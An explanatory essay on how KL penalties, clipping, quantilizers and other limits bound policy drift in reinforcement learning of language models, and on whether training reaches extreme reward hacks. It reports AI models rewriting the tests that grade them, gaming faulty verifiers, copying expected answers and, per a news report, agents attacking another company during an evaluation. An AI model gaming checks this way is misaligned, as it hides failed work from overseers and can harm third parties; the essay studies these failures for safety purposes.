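A limit on total drift has to measure distance from something that stays fixed during training. The most common choice is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting policy. This limit doesn't grow with the number of updates. However, recent training recipes have weakened the penalty, replaced its reference policy partway through training, or dropped it. Even a strict limit on KL divergence can let a very rare answer become fairly common. Some other limits control this better, but they reduce performance.

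### A penalty toward a fixed reference

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is usually the starting policy, and β is the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs. For a single choice, the reasoning used for the entropy bonus shows that at the best policy the quantity

reward − β × ln(policy ÷ reference)

must be the same for every answer. It follows that

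best policy is proportional to reference × exp(reward/β)

Unlike the formula for the entropy bonus, this one contains the starting probabilities. If two answers are equally good and one starts out a million times less likely, it stays a million times less likely. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

The result also holds for tasks with many steps when an action's long-term value, including later penalties, replaces the reward (Liu, 2026, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*).

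A training run can also combine this penalty with one of weight λ on the distance from the previous policy. Each update then becomes

new policy is proportional to previous^(λ/(λ+β)) × reference^(β/(λ+β)) × exp(reward/(λ+β))

With fixed rewards, repeated updates settle at a policy proportional to reference × exp(reward/β). The weight λ of the penalty toward the previous policy changes only how quickly training gets there. Without the reference penalty, the policy doesn't settle there, because *n* updates are equivalent to one update with a penalty weight of λ/*n*, which shrinks as training continues.

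### How far the penalty lets a policy go

The reference policy pays no penalty, so the best policy must score at least as well after paying its own. Rearranging this gives

KL(policy ‖ reference) ≤ gain in expected reward ÷ β ≤ reward range ÷ β

The bound applies to any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective. It therefore holds throughout a run in which that objective never falls below its starting value, regardless of the number of updates.

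The table shows the bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The last column gives the reward advantage an answer would need for its probability to rise from one in a billion to 50% under the best policy, if all other answers earn the same reward. This advantage is β × ln(1,000,000,000).

| β | Largest KL divergence | Reward advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 20 nats | 1.04 |
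| 0.001 | 1,000 nats | 0.021 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 nats | 0.0021 |

With β = 0.1, no answer can have the advantage it would need, because rewards differ by at most 1. With β = 0.0001, an advantage of about a fifth of a percentage point is enough. A limit of 10,000 nats would let the model always write one particular 1,000-token answer, even if the starting model gave each of its tokens a probability of only 1 in 22,000. The last three coefficients in the table come from real training setups.

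Implementation details can loosen the limit further. If the penalty averages the divergence over an answer's tokens, it limits the divergence per token, so the total divergence over a 1,000-token answer can be 1,000 times as large. GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the reward counts about four times as much relative to the penalty.

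A weak penalty also does little to correct random drift. Liu uses the identity that a policy's shortfall on the penalized objective equals β times its KL divergence from the best policy. With β = 0.0001, a policy 100 nats away from the best one scores only 0.01 lower.

### From KL targets to no penalty

The first researchers to train language models on human preferences adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, according to the RLHF Book. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below. Each adjustment changed β by at most 2%, so doubling it took at least 35 adjustments. A target limits drift more directly than a fixed coefficient, because β keeps growing while the divergence is above the target. Runs with different random seeds also ended at similar divergences, which made them easier to compare.

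Engineers later switched to small fixed coefficients for the penalty, such as 0.05 in the open-instruct training software. Many recipes for reasoning models, including *DAPO*, then removed the penalty.

Recipes for training agents have also dropped the penalty. The language model GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Kimi K3 uses neither a penalty nor a reference policy. TMax, a recipe for agents that work through a computer's command line, left the penalty out because, in tests, a small one made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

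Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF Book, gives two reasons for the change. The first is that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. The second is that when an agent takes 20 or more turns, training fails mainly because the policy drifts from the version that generated its data. Newer limits such as DPPO's address this drift, so they make each update more reliable without holding the policy near its starting point.

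### What happens when the reference moves

*Scaling Up RL* describes a prolonged training run at NVIDIA that kept a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001). The paper argues that removing the penalty suits models that haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning, whereas NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model could already reason in long chains. In the paper's comparison, the penalty slowed the loss of entropy.

It may seem odd that such a weak penalty could come to dominate the objective, as they report. One possible reason is the formula that estimates the divergence. For each sampled answer, it adds

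reference ÷ policy − ln(reference ÷ policy) − 1

The average over many samples equals the KL divergence, but single values can be very large. If the model happens to write an answer that is 22,000 times less likely than it was under the reference, the estimate is about 22,000. Multiplied by 0.0001, this is 2.2, which is more than the whole reward for a correct answer.

The training consisted of eight successive runs. Near the end of the first, performance became unstable, and when the researchers extended that run, scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply. They then replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, cleared the optimizer's running averages, and continued without changing the other settings. Validation scores rose again. They made further resets when improvement stalled. By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7 percentage points in math, 13.9 in coding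 and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

These results show that training could continue productively after a reset, but it's unclear how much the new reference contributed, because each reset also cleared the optimizer state and some came with other changes, such as sampling more answers per question.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training R1-Zero with β = 0.001 and replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the 10,400-step run had 26 stages. The researchers explain that a policy can diverge significantly from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that they wanted to balance exploration with stability. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

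Each time the reference policy is replaced, measured drift restarts at zero. Suppose an answer starts with a probability of one in a million and earns 1 more reward than every other answer, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. With a fixed reference, the best policy gives that answer 2.2% of the time, however long training lasts. If training reaches this policy and adopts it as the new reference, the best policy in the second stage gives the answer 99.8% of the time. That policy is only 3.8 nats from the new reference but 13.8 nats from the original one, more than the 10 nats that a fixed reference would allow.

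With fixed rewards, *k* completed stages are equivalent to one stage with a penalty coefficient of β/*k*. For R1-Zero's 26 stages, that coefficient would be about 0.00004. Replacing the reference after every update would make the penalty pull each new policy toward the previous one.

The per-update limit in DeepSeek's training was also loose. For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, R1-Zero's successor, the researchers set the clipping parameter to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. This raises the upper limit on the ratio to 11 and leaves no lower limit, since a ratio can't be negative. They report that smaller values removed the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while larger ones could make training unstable.

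### Rare answers cost little divergence

Keeping the reference fixed and the total KL divergence small still leaves room for rare extremes. If an answer's probability rises from *q* to α and all other answers shrink in proportion, the divergence is roughly

α × ln(α/*q*) + (1 − α) × ln(1 − α)

Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to 1% requires a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.15 nats. Raising it to 10% takes 1.7 nats, and making it certain takes 20.7. The starting probability matters little. An answer that starts a thousand times more likely, at one in a million, still takes 0.08 nats to reach 1%.

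An answer given 1% of the time would appear about 10,000 times in a million conversations. If that answer were catastrophic, nobody could detect the danger from an average divergence of 0.15 nats.

Whether training makes such a change depends on the reward. With β = 0.1, the penalty for 0.15 nats is 0.015. Giving the answer 1% of the time offsets this penalty only if the answer earns at least 1.5 more reward than the usual answers, which is impossible when rewards run from 0 to 1. With β = 0.0001, an advantage of 0.0015 would be enough.

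### When reward errors have heavy tails

If a reward has no upper limit, rare answers with extreme rewards can be worthwhile at any β. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. They prove that the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds *t* falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/*t*³. A policy could produce an error above *t* with probability 1/*t* and otherwise behave as before. For large *t*, this would raise the average error by at least about 1, because the errors above *t* contribute more than *t* × 1/*t* = 1 to the average. The table gives this policy's KL divergence from the original.

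| Error threshold *t* | New probability of exceeding it | KL if the tail is 1/*t*³ | KL if the tail is exp(−*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less KL divergence as the extreme becomes rarer and larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while their true value is no higher than the original policy's. With the exponential tail, the required divergence doesn't shrink, so limiting the divergence also limits the average error.

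They also prove that weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true value rise without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

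These tests don't rule out heavy tails, because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Even light tails wouldn't guarantee safety. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell after its peak, which shouldn't happen with independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors weren't independent of quality, so answers that exploited the proxy also tended to be worse.

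The theorem shows that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but training may not find them. A bounded reward, such as pass/fail, avoids the heavy-tailed case. However, capping a reward can introduce a new error if the real stakes have no cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system that ignores the size of very large losses because they all receive the same reward.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

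Early stopping limits the total change by ending the run. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, but neither method indicates in advance when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from an assumption about how wrong the proxy can be.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much they disagree.

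Training first moves straight along the proxy's direction. When one of the frequencies reaches zero, it can't fall further, so the path bends and the proxy rises more slowly for the same distance. If the path is now at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward's direction can be as large as φ + θ. The true reward can't fall as long as this sum is at most 90°, or equivalently, cos φ ≥ sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy's current rate of gain as a share of its maximum rate, training should stop when that share drops below sin θ. For θ = 30°, the threshold is half the maximum rate.

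The rule guarantees that the true reward never falls during training, for any true reward within the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it.

Stopping early gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem, because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward might begin to fall. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on θ. If the limit is too low, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without the rule. For a large network, estimating how often the policy takes each action in each situation would also take a lot of computation, and the estimates would be imprecise.

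DeepSeek used a cruder form of early stopping in the last stage of R1's training. It included preference-model rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on these rewards could lead the model to exploit them.

### Measuring the situations a policy reaches

Small changes in behavior can lead to very different situations. A self-driving car that steers slightly further left at every moment changes each action only a little, but it soon reaches places where the original policy never drove. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalize changes in how often a policy visits each combination of situation and action. They measure these changes with the chi-squared divergence:

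χ² = sum over combinations of (new frequency)² ÷ base frequency − 1

The base frequencies come from a base policy, such as the starting policy. Because χ² squares the new frequency, it becomes very large when a rare answer becomes much more common. For example, raising one answer's frequency from one in a billion to 1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a χ² of about 100,000.

Their guarantee requires the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation, *r*, over what the base policy does. The proxy then consists of a part that follows the true reward and a part unrelated to it. A policy's gain from the unrelated part can't exceed √((1 − *r*²) × χ²), so

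gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)] ÷ *r*

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. If *r* = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and on a language model trained with a learned reward. In the traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of the cars and the true goal was a short total commute. The two agreed well under a policy that imitated human drivers. In every setting, optimizing the proxy alone reduced the true reward below that of the base policy.

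With a penalty on visited situations and actions, the true reward rose above the base policy's in every setting. In some settings, the usual penalty on action probabilities was hard to tune because it either failed to prevent exploitation of the proxy or left little room for improvement. Using χ² instead of KL divergence often gave a higher true reward and made the results less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

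The method has limitations. Nobody can list every situation in a realistic task, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence using a second network trained to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the base policy's. The designers also don't know *r*, because they can't measure the true reward directly. And the correlation covers only situations the base policy reaches, so the guarantee applies only to policies that stay within those situations.

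### Capping the total probability ratio

PPO aims to cap the probability ratio in each update, but these ratios can multiply over a run. A quantilizer instead caps the ratio between the final policy and a fixed base policy. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as a safer alternative to maximizing an incomplete goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

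A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by their proxy reward and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* = 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy causes a harm once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000, even if the harmful action has the highest proxy reward.

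Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar cap, since it makes no answer more than *n* times as likely. It therefore limits rare extremes much more strictly than a KL limit of the same size would.

A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a χ² divergence of 99 from its base policy. The table shows what would happen if a designer used either number as the only limit.

| Limit on the whole run | Highest probability for an answer that starts at one in a billion |
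|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 25% |
| χ² of at most 99 | 0.03% |
| Ratio of at most 100 | 0.00001% |

All three limits permit the quantilizer itself, but they differ enormously in the rare extremes they allow.

The cap has to apply to whole answers or whole courses of action, because the ratios of single tokens multiply along an answer.

The guarantee also depends on what the reward leaves out. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that quantilizers give the best possible lower bound on performance when the reward omits only harms. If the reward also omits benefits, a quantilizer may lose something valuable that the base policy provided.

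### How safe and capable is the starting policy?

A cap on the total ratio protects people only if the base policy rarely causes harm. If it causes harm 1% of the time, a 1% quantilizer might cause harm every time. In the earlier example of a model that exploits a flaw in its programming tests 9% of the time, a ratio of 10 could raise this to 90%. KL and χ² penalties have the same weakness, since both are small for reinforcing behavior that is already common. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't require a safe starting policy, but it guarantees only that the policy won't become worse than it was.

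*When to use quantilization* bases its argument on human demonstrations. People may forget some failures when they write a reward, but they are less likely to forget mistakes they often make themselves. Failures missing from the reward should therefore be rare in the demonstrations, and a ratio cap keeps them fairly rare. They may not be rare in the outputs of a language model that learned from large amounts of internet text.

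If the total change is bounded, the starting policy also limits what training can achieve. A 1% quantilizer makes any output at most 100 times more likely, so a brilliant solution that the starting policy produces once in a million attempts would appear at most once in 10,000. The same cap would have ruled out systems like OpenAI Five, whose starting policy played at random.

If a model is already fairly capable, capping how much training can multiply the probability of any whole answer may reduce its gains only moderately. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, a factor of about five, so a cap of 5 would have allowed the entire gain if the starting model had been equally likely to solve every problem. Problems that the starting model solved once in a thousand attempts would have needed a cap close to 1,000 to be solved reliably.

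## Do step-limited training runs still reach extreme solutions?

Training with per-update limits often produces unintended solutions, but the known cases are far milder than the most extreme ones imaginable. A policy learns mainly from what it tries, so a short run may never find a very rare strategy. This protection weakens as runs get longer, and it can fail if a series of small changes leads to the strategy, each earning slightly more reward.

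### The case for expecting familiar behavior

*How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base model*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, opens with an example in which someone asks a powerful device to get their mother out of a burning building. The building explodes and throws her out, which satisfies the request. According to the post, failures like this were very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but are fairly uncommon in language models. The post considers whether modern training methods could explain the difference.

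As the post notes, training reinforces actions that have worked and changes the policy only a little at each update. Suppose a model has learned in training that carrying the mother out through the front door is good and leaving her inside is bad. The post argues that the model generally won't blow up the building, even if doing so would earn a high reward, unless similar strategies have already worked for it.

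The post claims only that this makes such failures less likely. It concedes that limiting changes in outcomes would be better than limiting changes in actions.

A commenter replied that penalizing KL divergence mostly affects a model's sentences. The penalty keeps the model from writing gibberish but does little to restrain its long-term plans, so the model can still exploit a flawed reward while writing well.

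Suppose, for example, that a model follows a harmful plan in 1% of its answers, and training raises that to 99% without changing how the model words either plan. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then 4.5 nats per answer, regardless of answer length. A change in style that adds 0.05 nats per token comes to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. A KL limit that allows the new style is therefore loose enough to allow the new plan.

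But the reply doesn't address the other half of the argument, that training can only reward a plan the policy has already sampled. This would be true even without limits on each update, because the policy learns from its own attempts.

The starting policy may also explain the contrast between game-playing systems and language models better than the limits do. OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents described below both trained with PPO, so at least some of the older systems had the same kind of limit as today's language models. But these game-playing agents started with random behavior, whereas language models start by imitating human-written text.

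### How rare is too rare?

If a strategy has probability *p* in each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) sampled 256 answers at each of 200 steps, or 51,200 in total. A run of 10,400 steps, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would sample about 5.3 million answers at 512 per step.

| Answers sampled | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million strategy | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion strategy |
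|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 5.3 million | 99.5% | 0.5% |

A limit on each update can make a rare strategy take longer to become common, because one success is usually not enough. If each success can raise the strategy's probability by at most 20%, a one-in-a-million strategy becomes a 1.2-in-a-million strategy after the first. The next success then takes another 833,000 attempts on average, and the one after that takes 694,000. In total, the strategy takes about 6 million attempts to become common. If the first success could make it a hundred times more likely, the total would be only about 1 million.

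PPO's clipping limits changes in a whole answer's probability much less than this, because it applies to each token separately. In the earlier example, an answer has ten uncertain tokens, each with a probability of 25%. If each token becomes 20% more likely, the whole answer becomes 6.2 times as likely. The expected total is then about 1.25 million attempts, only slightly more than the 1.05 million needed to see the answer once.

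*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, tested how much rarity matters. The company asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each run had 100 steps, with 128 answers per step.

| Rewarded word | Share of answers containing it at the start | Steps until half of answers contained it |
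|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

For words that started above about 1%, each doubling of the starting share reduced the time needed by three to five steps. This implies growth of 15% to 26% per step, close to the 20% that PPO's usual upper limit allows, though the experiment didn't test whether clipping caused this growth rate. Rarer words took longer because the model first had to use them by chance. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would have appeared about once every five steps.

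Prime Intellect concludes that no degree of rarity is safe as long as the starting probability isn't zero. The experiment doesn't establish this for runs of limited length. A one-in-a-million strategy would have had a 1.3% chance of appearing in the 12,800 answers of a run, and the rarest word tested was about 1,600 times as common as that. The lowest starting rates are also uncertain. All the figures are consistent with counts out of 640 answers, and if that was the sample size, "Tuesday" had appeared only once.

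### Reaching a strategy that was never sampled

A strategy that is far too rare to sample at the start of training can still become common later, because each update changes what the policy is likely to sample next.

In the earlier example of a robot whose motor torque follows a bell curve, suppose more torque always earns more reward. Each update then shifts the center of the curve toward the above-average torques in its batch. At TRPO's usual limit, the center can move 14 widths in 100 updates. The starting policy would have produced a torque that large with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴, so no training run could have found it by sampling from that policy.

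The same can happen when an extreme strategy combines separate habits. Suppose there are ten, and each appears independently in 1% of answers. All ten then appear together with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If the reward requires the full combination, training will almost certainly never find it. But if each habit earns a small reward by itself, training can reinforce all ten immediately because each is already common enough. Under ratio limits of 0.8 to 1.2, each can rise from 1% to 99% in 40 updates, and about 90% of answers then contain the full combination. If each habit earns a reward only once the previous one is established, reaching that point could take about 400 updates.

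These paths depend on the intermediate steps earning more reward. If half of a strategy earns less than ordinary behavior, training will discourage it before the policy reaches the other half. The exploding building suits the LessWrong argument because a small explosion wouldn't get the mother partway out. A goal such as making people smile more often can be achieved gradually, so training could go a long way toward it in small steps.

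In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI used PPO to train two teams of simulated agents against each other at hide-and-seek. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes and ramps in the play area.

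The agents began by running and chasing. Their later strategies appeared at roughly these points in training:

- After 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes.
- After 100 million, seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
- After 110 million, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them in place.
- After 380 million, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter.

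The last strategy worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. Hiders then learned to lock every box before building a shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the final stage and were surprised by what followed. They report that agents were very good at exploiting small inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

Riding a box helps a seeker only if there is a shelter to break into, and seekers had little reason to try it while they could use the ramps. Each strategy therefore made the next one worth learning. PPO's limit on each update didn't stop the agents from completing this sequence, though they needed an enormous amount of experience to do so.

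Competition between the teams matters here because whenever one team improved, the other had something new to learn. A single agent with a fixed reward may instead get stuck on a strategy that no small change improves.

A neural network can also change its behavior in ways that training never rewarded directly. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points because the model had begun to write a different kind of story. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) reports that Anthropic showed in 2025 that models that learned to exploit their rewards on coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. According to the LessWrong argument, training can produce a drastic strategy if something similar has succeeded before. These results suggest that the earlier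 success may not need to be very similar.

### Flawed rewards in simulated tasks

The hide-and-seek reward measured what its designers wanted, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and an Atari game. They trained policies of different sizes on each one and measured both the flawed reward and the intended one.

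With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned less of the intended reward. Four of these drops were sudden, all in the traffic and pandemic tasks, which used PPO. The fifth was in the glucose task, which used soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method. Neither PPO's clipping nor soft actor-critic's reward for varied actions prevented the drops.

One traffic task had the same flaw as Laidlaw and colleagues'. It rewarded average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway while slowing the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This raised average speed because highway traffic no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress.

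The sudden changes appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so they don't show that a policy changes abruptly during a single run. Pan and colleagues varied the length of training only in the Atari game. There, the flawed and intended rewards rose together at first, then the intended reward fell as training continued. That run used IMPALA, which doesn't have PPO's clipping.

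### Flawed rewards in language models

Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Several 2026 studies used GRPO to train language models on flawed rewards, and their results differ mainly because the models differed at the start of training.

The model changed fastest where the exploit was already common. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a faulty checker accepted 69.5% of a model's test answers before reinforcement learning, although only 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, which used only 320 training answers in total, the checker accepted 99.4% of the test answers, although only 2.2% were correct. Exploits rose from 56% to 98% of the accepted answers.

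Wu and Tang allowed two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, to change the tests that graded their programs, but didn't suggest it. Training used a learning rate of 0.00007 and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. From the first step, the models tampered with the tests in many of their answers, but most of these attempts failed because their programs couldn't pass the replacement tests they had written. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly wrote ordinary solutions. After that, they began tampering again, in a different way that reliably succeeded.

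By the end, the larger model tampered with the tests in 99.9% of its answers to new problems and the smaller one in 78.9%. The same three phases appeared in all five runs of each model.

Wu and Tang traced the return of tampering to too little reward for honest work. When the problems were easier, the larger model kept solving them and never went back to tampering, but the smaller model still went back. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models switched to tampering sooner. Prime Intellect similarly found that the hidden word spread more slowly when the visible task was difficult but the model could still improve at it.

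The best evidence for the sampling requirement comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which trained eight models on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could earn the reward by changing the puzzle or its test. Only two learned to do this. The other six got better at solving the puzzles, even though the flaw was present throughout.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which exploited the flaw. The fine-tuned models still almost never exploited it when reinforcement learning began, but most learned to do so within 100 steps. One 7-billion-parameter model reached an exploit rate of 96%. Some smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B never learned the exploit.

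When the researchers removed the exploiting examples before fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model, exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The training procedure was the same in both cases, so the starting policy caused the difference, not any limit on the updates.

On a separate set of programming problems, three of the trained models also began to use a different exploit from the one they had learned, copying expected answers from the visible tests. In one model, solutions with copied answers rose from 4% to 41% of those that passed the visible tests.

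EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that reward hacking can be hard to produce. In experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models learned to exploit rewards very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for flaws.

### What changes the timing?

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collects 325 GRPO runs on coding problems, with more than 19 million answers. Most runs used a learning rate of 0.00007 with LoRA adapters, gradient clipping and a KL penalty of 0.001. The paper defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited the reward.

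A model that exploited the reward more often at the start didn't always reach onset sooner. Sampling more answers per problem tended to make onset earlier, as the sampling requirement predicts, because rare exploits had more chances to appear. Starting with easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct answers are rare and exploits have less competition.

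In ten runs of the larger model, lowering the learning rate to 0.00003, less than half the usual rate, apparently kept exploitation from ever becoming dominant. The paper's prediction error for these runs is exactly zero, which is what its method would give if every real and simulated run ended before onset. This is some of the best evidence that small steps can keep a run of fixed length away from an unintended solution, but it doesn't show whether a longer run would have reached it.

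### Unintended solutions and the most extreme ones

These experiments show that per-update limits don't prevent unintended solutions, but not that training finds the highest-scoring solution possible, which is what Yudkowsky's edge instantiation hypothesis is about.

A pass/fail reward does little to push training toward extreme solutions, because once an exploit earns full reward, a more drastic one can't earn more. In *Countdown-Code*, one model changed the puzzle to match an answer it could calculate, while another disabled the test. Both earned the same reward for each success, and seizing control of the computer running the test would not have earned either model more. On-policy training also tends to move toward a nearby successful policy, which favors modest exploits over drastic ones.

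A reward that can keep rising gives less protection against extreme solutions. If more smiles always earn more reward, a more extreme solution always scores higher. Whether training reaches such solutions depends on whether the policy can sample each improvement and whether the run is long enough.

Language model agents have also found drastic solutions outside experiments like these. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to do well in an evaluation. Because this happened in an evaluation, it doesn't by itself show what training had reinforced.

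According to The Decoder, the AI evaluation organization METR says a thorough investigation would need access to training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. The same information would show whether the incident fits the LessWrong argument, which it would if similar attacks had succeeded in training. If none had, the incident would be strong evidence that a model can generalize to drastic strategies it has never practiced.

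### A chance to notice and stop

Limits on each update can still help by giving people time to react. Suppose an exploit becomes 20% more common with every update, and someone reviews 100 answers after each update. By the time the exploit reaches 1% of answers, the reviewer has a 99.8% chance of having seen at least one example. The exploit then takes 22 more updates to reach 50%, during which engineers can stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint.

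This benefit depends on frequent checks and a strict limit. If the reviewer checks only once every 50 updates, the exploit's probability could rise from 0.01% to about 76% between checks, even with ratio limits of 0.8 to 1.2. With an upper limit of 11, which DeepSeek used for one stage of R1's training, the probability could rise from 0.01% to 100% in four updates.

Real changes can also be fast. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the share of answers containing a rewarded word typically rose from almost zero to half in about 20 steps. A 100-step run took about half an hour, so the change took roughly six minutes, and only an automatic check would have caught it in time.

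An early decline in tampering can also mislead. In Wu and Tang's runs, there was less tampering at step 20 than at the start, which might have suggested that the problem was going away, but tampering became dominant soon afterwards.

Measuring how far a policy has moved doesn't reliably identify problem policies either. Pan and colleagues tested this by comparing policies' action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%, one distance measure scored 89% on a traffic task but only 45% on the pandemic task. Every measure they report scored below 60% on at least one task.

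EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of exploits while they were still too rare to sample directly, but early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from runs of a small model and predicts when a larger model will reach onset. Its median prediction was off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for predictions based on five real runs of the larger model. In real training, four new problem orders chosen with the simulator delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

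Engineers can't always remove an exploit they notice. Deng and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that models were finding new exploits faster than developers could filter or fix them. Engineers can still stop the run, but they then lose whatever useful learning would have followed.

A gradual rise in frequency also doesn't make the actions milder. If a policy blows up the building in one attempt out of a thousand, that explosion does as much damage as any other. In a simulation, engineers can discard the policy and go back to a checkpoint, but if the system learns while acting in the real world, the first example they notice may already have done the harm.
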